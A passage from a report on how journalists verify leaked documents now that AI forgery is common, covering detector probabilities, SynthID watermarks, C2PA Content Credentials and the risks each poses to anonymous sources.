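| Reporters' time, at two hours per document | 370 hours | 1,990 hours |

Even in the flood, the independent check raises the genuine share from 10 to about 89 per cent because it passes so few fakes. Passing every genuine document instead of 80 per cent would raise the share only to 91 per cent, while passing 10 per cent of the fakes instead of 1 per cent would reduce it to 46 per cent.

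The last row of the table shows the remaining harm. The newsroom ends up with the same 76 genuine documents in both cases, but the flood of forgeries increases the work from about nine weeks to about a year for one reporter. A small newsroom would probably stop reading its tip line long before the year was up. It might also make the detector stricter to leave fewer documents to read, but it would then discard more genuine leaks unread.

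A flood of forgeries hurts anonymous sources most, because newsrooms can check who other sources are. If a reporter has met the engineer from the previous sections and seen proof that she works at the AI company, the chance that her documents are genuine is far higher than one in ten, even before anyone tests them.

### What detectors and watermarks can establish

Detectors are software trained to recognise traces that AI generators leave in a picture, recording or text. The obvious traces are disappearing. Van Ess recalls an experienced fact-checker who declared an AI-made image authentic because the hand had five fingers, a test that had worked when generators often drew six. In his guide, he tells reporters to expect a probability and combine it with other evidence.

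Reporters at the workshop found the probabilities given by AI-detection tools hard to use. If a tool gives a 70 per cent chance that an image is not AI-generated, an editor still has to decide whether to publish, and cannot explain the figure to readers because the tool doesn't show how it was calculated.

The deeper problem is that detectors look for signs of AI, while reporters need to know whether a document is forged. A person can forge a memo in an ordinary word processor without using AI, and officials now use AI to write real documents. The Texas deputies who searched for a woman after her abortion used an AI tool to help write their report, so a detector would have been correct to flag the text even though the report was real. As more offices work this way, AI traces in a leaked document will become weaker evidence that it is forged.

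AI companies add watermarks deliberately, so a watermark is more reliable than a trace. SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI also uses for images, alters pixels too slightly to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. Its designers built the pattern to survive ordinary cropping and compression. Finding it is strong evidence that an AI tool made or edited the picture, as with the false photograph of von der Leyen.

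The absence of a watermark is very weak evidence that a document is genuine, because a forger can use a generator that doesn't add one, such as an open-weight model on a home computer, or can avoid AI altogether. The Chicago notice also shows that a watermark can't distinguish an invented page from a real one that somebody has tidied up with AI.

A case from July 2026 shows that it can be easier to prove an image fake than to prove one genuine. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a fake photograph of the American senator Mitch McConnell on life support, which a watermark eventually exposed. A few days later, McConnell's office released a real photograph to end the rumours. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others reported a low probability that AI was used, but none could prove that it was genuine. Reporters who want to publish a leaked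 document face the harder task, because they have to show that it is real.

### Origin data, and the sources it can expose

The main attempt to prove that material is genuine is a standard called Content Credentials, which the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed with the support of Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and several newsrooms. When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it attaches a signed record, called a manifest, that identifies the device. Editing software that supports the standard then adds an entry for each significant change. If somebody alters the picture with other software, the signature no longer matches.

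In practice, the record is often lost before it reaches the reader. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation whose photo software deleted these records, called manifests, until its supplier agreed to fix the problem. The organisation can now keep them for its own use, but its publishing system still removes them before readers see the picture. Social media platforms also routinely remove such data.

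Even an intact manifest proves only which device took a picture and what happened to the file afterwards. If somebody printed a forged memo and photographed it with a camera that attaches credentials, the photograph's credentials would be valid.

Most leaked documents would never have a manifest. Suppose the engineer photographs a chat log on her office screen. The photograph is a new file that contains neither the original's hash nor any signature it had, and its metadata describes her phone. If the newsroom retypes the log to protect her, as careful newsrooms sometimes do, the photograph's metadata is lost too. Some AI companies can also watermark text by slightly favouring certain words. Such a watermark could survive retyping, but it would show only that a model wrote the words.

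A source also has good reason to remove these marks. A manifest can contain the time, the place and details of the camera, which an employer could use to identify who photographed a screen. Schellmann and colleagues warn that publishing a full manifest could reveal an anonymous source's location, and that authoritarian governments could use manifests to track reporters. Some news organisations therefore send photographers into hostile places with cameras that don't support the standard, so their pictures from those places look less verified than others.

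Insiders who leak face the same problem. If readers come to expect credentials, a file from a whistleblower who has removed every identifying mark will look just like a forger's. The newsroom can keep the marked original and publish a clean copy, but readers would then be relying on the newsroom's word, as they mostly did before the standard existed. One long-established news organisation declined to join C2PA for roughly this reason. Its representative argued at the workshop that its name already gave it credibility.

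### Paper was always easy to forge

A sceptic can reply that forged documents are not new. Anyone with a typewriter and letterhead could forge a memo, and a word processor was enough to make the documents that embarrassed CBS in 2004. Good reporters never relied on how a page looked. They believed the Panama Papers because the files matched a million documents from an earlier source, and the Texas search because it appeared in the logs of three unconnected police departments. A more convincing fake page would not have affected either check.

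The sceptic is right that proof comes mainly from independent checks, and the 2026 cases support this. Reporters settled whether the Chicago notice was authentic by asking the people who had sent and received it, while four detectors gave the wrong answer. The independent check also provides most of the evidence in the invented example.

But AI also weakens some of the checks that reporters used to count as corroboration, such as internal consistency. A language model can generate years of correspondence from a single list of facts and check each message against it. Inconsistencies will still expose careless forgers, but consistency is no longer good evidence that an archive is real.

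Material found online has the same weakness. Schellmann and colleagues point out that forgers can cheaply produce a working website, with a plausible history, for an organisation that doesn't exist. News coverage may be unreliable too. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* describes an investigation by the news site Futurism into a company that had bought dozens of real publications and filled them with thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, many with invented credentials. A reporter who finds a claim repeated on five such sites has at most one source for it.

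Phone calls have become less safe because software can copy a voice from a few seconds of recording. Van Ess cites a 2019 case in which the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his German boss and asked for a large transfer. The executive became suspicious only when a second call came from an Austrian number. Participants at the workshop said there was often no reliable way to tell whether the person on a video call was human.

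Reporters can deal with most of this using older methods. They can hang up and call back on a number they already had, ask about something only the real person would know, or travel to meet the person. They can also favour records that the source could not have altered, such as the tax database's access log.

These methods take time, so forgery will do the most damage to leaks for which no outside record exists, such as a single page of instructions for a secret model, particularly if it comes from an anonymous source inside an organisation that answers no questions. Reporters may have to ask such a source for more documents, proof of employment or a meeting in person, and each request makes it easier for the employer to identify the source. John Doe could refuse to meet anyone because the reporters already had other files to compare with the leak, but reporters won't have such files for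 most sources who write to a newsroom today.
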